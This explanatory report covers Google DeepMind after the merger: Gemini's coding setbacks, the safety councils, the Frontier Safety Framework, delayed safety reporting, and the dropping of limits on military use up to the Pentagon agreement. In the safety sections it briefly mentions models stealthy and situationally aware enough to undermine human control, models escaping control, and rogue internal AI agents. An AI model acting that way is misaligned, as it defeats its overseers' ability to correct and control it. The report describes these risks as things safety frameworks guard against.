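Three Google DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One said the mistakes had started in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, its rivals were building agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and many of those tasks involve writing code. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in both areas. The engineers' account fits the delays, though Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had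 ranked first on agentic coding in the February index. Either Google fell behind very quickly or the index did not capture weaknesses the engineers could see in daily use.

Some people outside Google blamed Hassabis's interests. Axios reported that Dan Shipper, who runs the AI company Every, told his followers that Hassabis cared more about research such as world models, which learn to simulate an environment, than about coding. The engineer instead blamed Google's absorption in its existing business. Both could have drawn people away from coding.

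The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in August that Google's chances of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". Less than two months later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. The launch announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), listed "real-world coding" first among the model's uses. Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

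On 28 October Google followed it with Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on a new version of the index with a score of 59, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Carbon also came second on a separate index of coding agents, an area where Google had "historically underperformed", according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). At first, only selected cybersecurity specialists could use it, and it trailed several rivals on professional tasks, according to Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026). Google made it generally available on 10 November.

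Eight days later Google had a slightly better model, Gemini 4 Neon, but it ranked third, behind new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

Kavukcuoglu's promotion in August cannot explain much of this recovery. By then, Google had said it had begun training Gemini 4, and he had been taking over Hassabis's work for at least a year.

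### The merger or the race?

ChatGPT came out five months before the merger, so a comparison of DeepMind before and after April 2023 mixes the effects of both. The order of events helps separate them, because both laboratories were becoming more secretive and more interested in products before they merged. Hassabis was talking about the end of open research in January 2023, and Dean restricted publication at Google Brain in February. DeepMind was also considering a limited release of its own chatbot, Sparrow, in 2023.

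OpenAI also became more secretive, though it went through no such merger. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in early 2023 that it had been "wrong" to share its research so openly, according to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Sutskever cited the danger of powerful AI, whereas Dean cited competition. OpenAI later turned to advertising in search of steadier revenue. Anthropic, which had no merger either, built much of its business on coding tools. Hassabis blamed commercial pressure across the industry when he told Albergotti in 2026 that less open research was "a shame" but understandable.

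These comparisons suggest that DeepMind would have published less and built more products even without the merger. They are imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic had to earn or raise the money for their computers, while Google paid for DeepMind's work, so a separate DeepMind might have resisted commercial pressure for longer. But Google's search business was under threat, and Pichai seems unlikely to have left one of the company's two best AI laboratories out of the response.

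The merger probably changed how Google organised the work more than it changed research priorities. Gemini began as a joint project before April 2023, so Google might have built it without combining the laboratories. But two chief executives would each have had reason to protect their own models and chips whenever the joint project needed more. The merger gave Hassabis the authority to settle those disputes, and it introduced DeepMind's strike teams to people who had never worked that way.

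It is less clear that the merger made Google's models better than its rivals'. Mallaby points out that Gemini was outranking OpenAI's models within two and a half years. But the merged laboratory led in late 2025, fell well behind by summer 2026 and briefly led again that autumn, so its structure alone cannot explain its position. Relying on one main model also made a wrong decision about priorities more damaging, as when the laboratory neglected coding. Keeping two laboratories might not have prevented that mistake, since Google had two in 2022 and OpenAI still released the first popular chatbot.

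The merger's influence on publication limits is easiest to see in the blocking of papers that made Gemini look bad. Before 2023, a DeepMind researcher who found a flaw in a Google Brain language model was criticising another team's work. After the merger, the same researcher would have needed approval from managers whose main job was to make Gemini succeed. The merger's effect on the withholding of research methods is harder to isolate, because competition gave every laboratory a reason to hide its best ones.

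## What happened to safety work and to the limits on military use?

Google DeepMind's managers decide whether its models are safe enough to release. Since the merger, they have gained more safety researchers and a published set of rules. Over the same period, Google gave up the limits on military use that DeepMind's founders had obtained when they sold the company.

### The review groups and the safety teams

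Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has the clearest power over a model. It approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Two councils also work inside the unit. The Responsibility and Safety Council, whose chairs in 2025 included chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, reviews ethics and safety assessments (Google DeepMind, December 2025). The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, studies the risks of AGI and recommends precautions (Google DeepMind, April 2025). The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, advises the company on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI.

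Google says only the Launch Review forum has the authority to approve a release, which implies that it can also refuse one. The other bodies review or advise. All of them are internal, so Pichai could overrule any of them without an outsider's agreement, which he could not have done under the 3-3-3 board. The directors on the Futures Council could take a dispute to Alphabet's full board, which can overrule Pichai, but they would be acting for Alphabet's shareholders.

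The main research group on the dangers of advanced AI is the AGI Safety and Alignment team. It works on making models do what people intend and tests them for dangerous abilities. In August 2024 its leaders wrote that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year, so it had nearly doubled in about twenty months. They didn't give a headcount, so the team is hard to compare with the much larger effort to build Gemini.

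In April 2024 Pichai moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind so that they would work more closely with the people building the models. In August 2026, however, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people working on AI responsibility would move from Google DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Hassabis had given up the chief executive's job three weeks earlier.

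Members of the team feared they would lose access to the work of Gemini's developers and no longer know which questions to ask. Some requested transfers to research teams that were staying, but Google turned them down, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes and pointed out, correctly, that many of its teams work on safety. But if Pichai was right in 2024 that these staff work better near the models, the move should make their job harder.

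### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind first published the Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, in May 2024. Version 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) dates from 17 April 2026 and was still the latest version that July, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page.

The rules depend on *critical capability levels*, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions. A model reaches one level if the help it gives people with modest resources in a biological or chemical attack is expected to cause severe additional harm. It reaches another if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. Version 3.1 also added lower *tracked capability levels*. One covers a model that is stealthy and aware of its own situation to the point that Google cannot rule out the model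 undermining human control.

Before it first releases a frontier model, Google tests how close the model comes to each level. If the model reaches a critical level, staff add safeguards, try to break them, and write a structured argument, called a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case.

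Someone at Google can therefore stop a release, but Google has not said who, or what happens when its own teams disagree. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, criticised Google for not naming who can stop a release, but called the new version of the framework a meaningful improvement. The same reviewer noticed that Google wrote the new version in the name of "Google", where earlier versions used "Google DeepMind".

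Google also kept considerable discretion. It requires adequate safeguards against misuse only before an outside release, so it can keep training a dangerous model and using it internally. It can also consider whether another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for any one release, but if every laboratory follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

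### The Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Google has sometimes been slow to publish the results of its model tests. In 2023 it told the White House it would report on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about how it assessed its models' risks, including any part that governments and other outsiders played.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short model card (a summary of a model's design, uses and testing) on 16 April and a fuller report on 28 April. Google said that month that it considered the first version experimental. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of a "breach of trust". Google DeepMind told TIME that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI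 Security Institute, had examined the model.

The Seoul commitments set no deadline for such a report, so Google may have kept to their wording. But within days of the launch, it opened the "experimental" model to all Gemini app users. The public was exposed to any risks the model carried for weeks before anyone outside Google could read its assessment of them.

Google did better with Gemini 3 that November. It published its assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities with the launch, gave the AI Security Institute early access, and had independent evaluators such as Apollo Research assess the model.

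Outside reviewers have also become slightly more favourable to Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, ranked it third in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The company scored 2.01 out of 4, a C, behind Anthropic with 2.66 and OpenAI with 2.28, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). It had scored 1.76, a C-, in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its score rose by more than either rival's, though from a lower base. The institute also found that the leading companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models improved, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index's reviewers listed Google DeepMind among the companies turning to military work, which they considered an emerging risk.

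The Frontier Safety Framework covers "threat actors" who misuse a model and models that escape control. It has no category for what a government customer may lawfully do, so Google could comply with it fully and still sell Gemini to an army.

### The 2014 promise and what replaced it

Hassabis has said that the 2014 sale agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

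In 2018, DeepMind, Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The same year, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google published AI Principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The principles contributed to Google's decision that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

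After the merger, Google would have had to give up much more to keep the 2014 promise. While DeepMind was separate, Google could sell cloud computing to armed forces without including DeepMind's research. Once Google DeepMind was building Gemini, the promise, read literally, would have barred Google from supplying its main AI product to any military or intelligence agency.

In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking it to end its involvement with military organisations, TIME reported that August. They were worried about Google's cloud contracts, including Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's roughly $1.2 billion deal with the Israeli government. They wanted leaders to investigate any military use, cut off military users and create a body to prevent such use in future. Google replied that its Nimbus work was not aimed at military workloads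 relevant to weapons or intelligence, and that it followed its AI Principles.

On 4 February 2025, nine months after the letter, Hassabis and James Manyika announced new AI Principles that dropped Google's bans on weapons and surveillance. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. Google would now go ahead with projects where it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the harms. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework the same day.

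Google's old principles had listed things the company would not do, regardless of the benefits. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the removal of that list, but later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He may have meant that Google was still weighing harms against benefits, as it always had.

### The Pentagon agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Companies including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed agreements for classified use. Google signed in April, and its agreement lets the Pentagon run Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

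Nolan reports that after Google signed the Pentagon contract, over 580 employees, including senior researchers at DeepMind, asked Pichai in an open letter to reconsider. Turner says that he and more than 600 colleagues signed a letter before news of the contract broke, asking Pichai to refuse classified work. The contract said what the Pentagon "should not" do with the models, but Turner says this language was not binding, and the DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

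Hassabis defends such contracts by arguing that Google needs to work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. Google also had practical reasons to sign. The Pentagon had just punished the one company that refused, and could get similar models from several others, so refusing might have seriously harmed Google without changing what the military could do. Google still refuses some work. For example, it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. But it can only refuse uses it knows about, and under an agreement covering any lawful purpose on classified networks, it may never learn that Gemini has helped to choose a target.

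Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, gives the most detailed account of how employees tried to prevent the agreement. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign. He did not believe them and focused on Dean, whom he thought Google needed to keep. About 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Dean to intervene. In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, which reportedly made some officials worry that Google might later back out of a deal.

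Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body that Dean would appoint. The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days, and Google Cloud would hold two of its seven seats. Google's leaders could overrule it but would have to disclose that to AI staff in a yearly report. These powers were modest compared with those DeepMind's founders had once sought. Turner asked Dean over lunch to lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

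On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but expected an answer to take months. Turner never received an assessment. At the end of April, he learned through a Signal group chat that Google had signed. He left on 9 June.

The account is one-sided, and Turner did not know what Dean or Hassabis told Pichai in private. He infers that neither man pushed very hard, because the agreement contained no binding limits, but they may have pushed and lost. When Dean left Google in August, Turner credited him with honouring his 2018 pledge, though he acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon. Google's investment in Dean's new company makes the departure look less like a protest.

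In May, London staff tried a more formal route and launched a bid for union recognition, which Nolan describes as the first at a frontier AI laboratory. She traces the bid to anger over the 2025 change to the AI Principles, with the Pentagon agreement as the final trigger. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides then disagreed over which staff the union should represent. In August, Google said that the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith.

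Even a successful bid might not give staff a say over military contracts. A union can seek recognition through a statutory process if a British employer refuses it, but that process covers bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree to discuss anything else. Investors have limited power too. In June the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed a call for oversight of how governments use Google's AI and cloud technology, according to Fortune, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes.

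### Hassabis's case for influence

Hassabis no longer thinks a separate structure would have solved the problem. He told Mallaby that he had first wanted AI safety to be "trustless", meaning it would not depend on anyone's good intentions. After the talks with Google failed, he worked on "creating real trust" instead.

He argued in part that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to ...". Mallaby supports him with two examples. In March 2019 Google appointed an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. Employees objected to one of the members, and Google dissolved the council less than two weeks after appointing it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days of his dismissal.

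OpenAI's board is a better test than the Google council, which had no power to block anything and collapsed before it could advise on a difficult case. OpenAI's board had full legal authority and used it, but lost because the employees could take much of the company's value to Microsoft. A board evidently needs the support of staff and funders as well as legal power. A laboratory without a board is not necessarily safer, since Turner points out that an executive faces the same pressure in a crisis and also has shares in the company, friendships there and a self-image tied to it.

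Hassabis also argues that rules written years in advance set the wrong limits. The 2014 promise partly supports him, because taken literally it would have barred DeepMind's technology from missile defence, which even Turner's proposal allowed. But Turner responded by writing a narrower rule. Google DeepMind has similarly revised its Frontier Safety Framework three times in under two years while keeping written thresholds.

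The argument then depends on trust giving Hassabis a say when it matters. He wanted to be "at the table" to help decide safety issues as they arose. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind when Google removed the weapons ban and when it signed with the Pentagon, and the founders' promise did not last. He may have prevented something worse, or he may have come to agree with Google about military work, in which case his influence did not fail. But that would still be a problem for his argument, because a promise that depends on one person's influence lasts only as long as that person wants to keep it.

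Safety research fits his argument better. Under Hassabis, the alignment team grew, outside evaluators tested Gemini 3, and in June 2026 the laboratory published a plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents. No independent board made Google do any of this. Still, two other companies had adopted safety frameworks before Google DeepMind did, so Hassabis's standing with Pichai cannot be the whole explanation. Safety work was also much easier for Google to accept than a refusal to deal with the Pentagon, because the work helped Google release its models and did not require the company to give up a customer.

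Much of Hassabis's influence came from running the laboratory. Since August 2026 he has only advised the people who run it, though he also works with Pichai on what the two called "strategic and global AGI matters".
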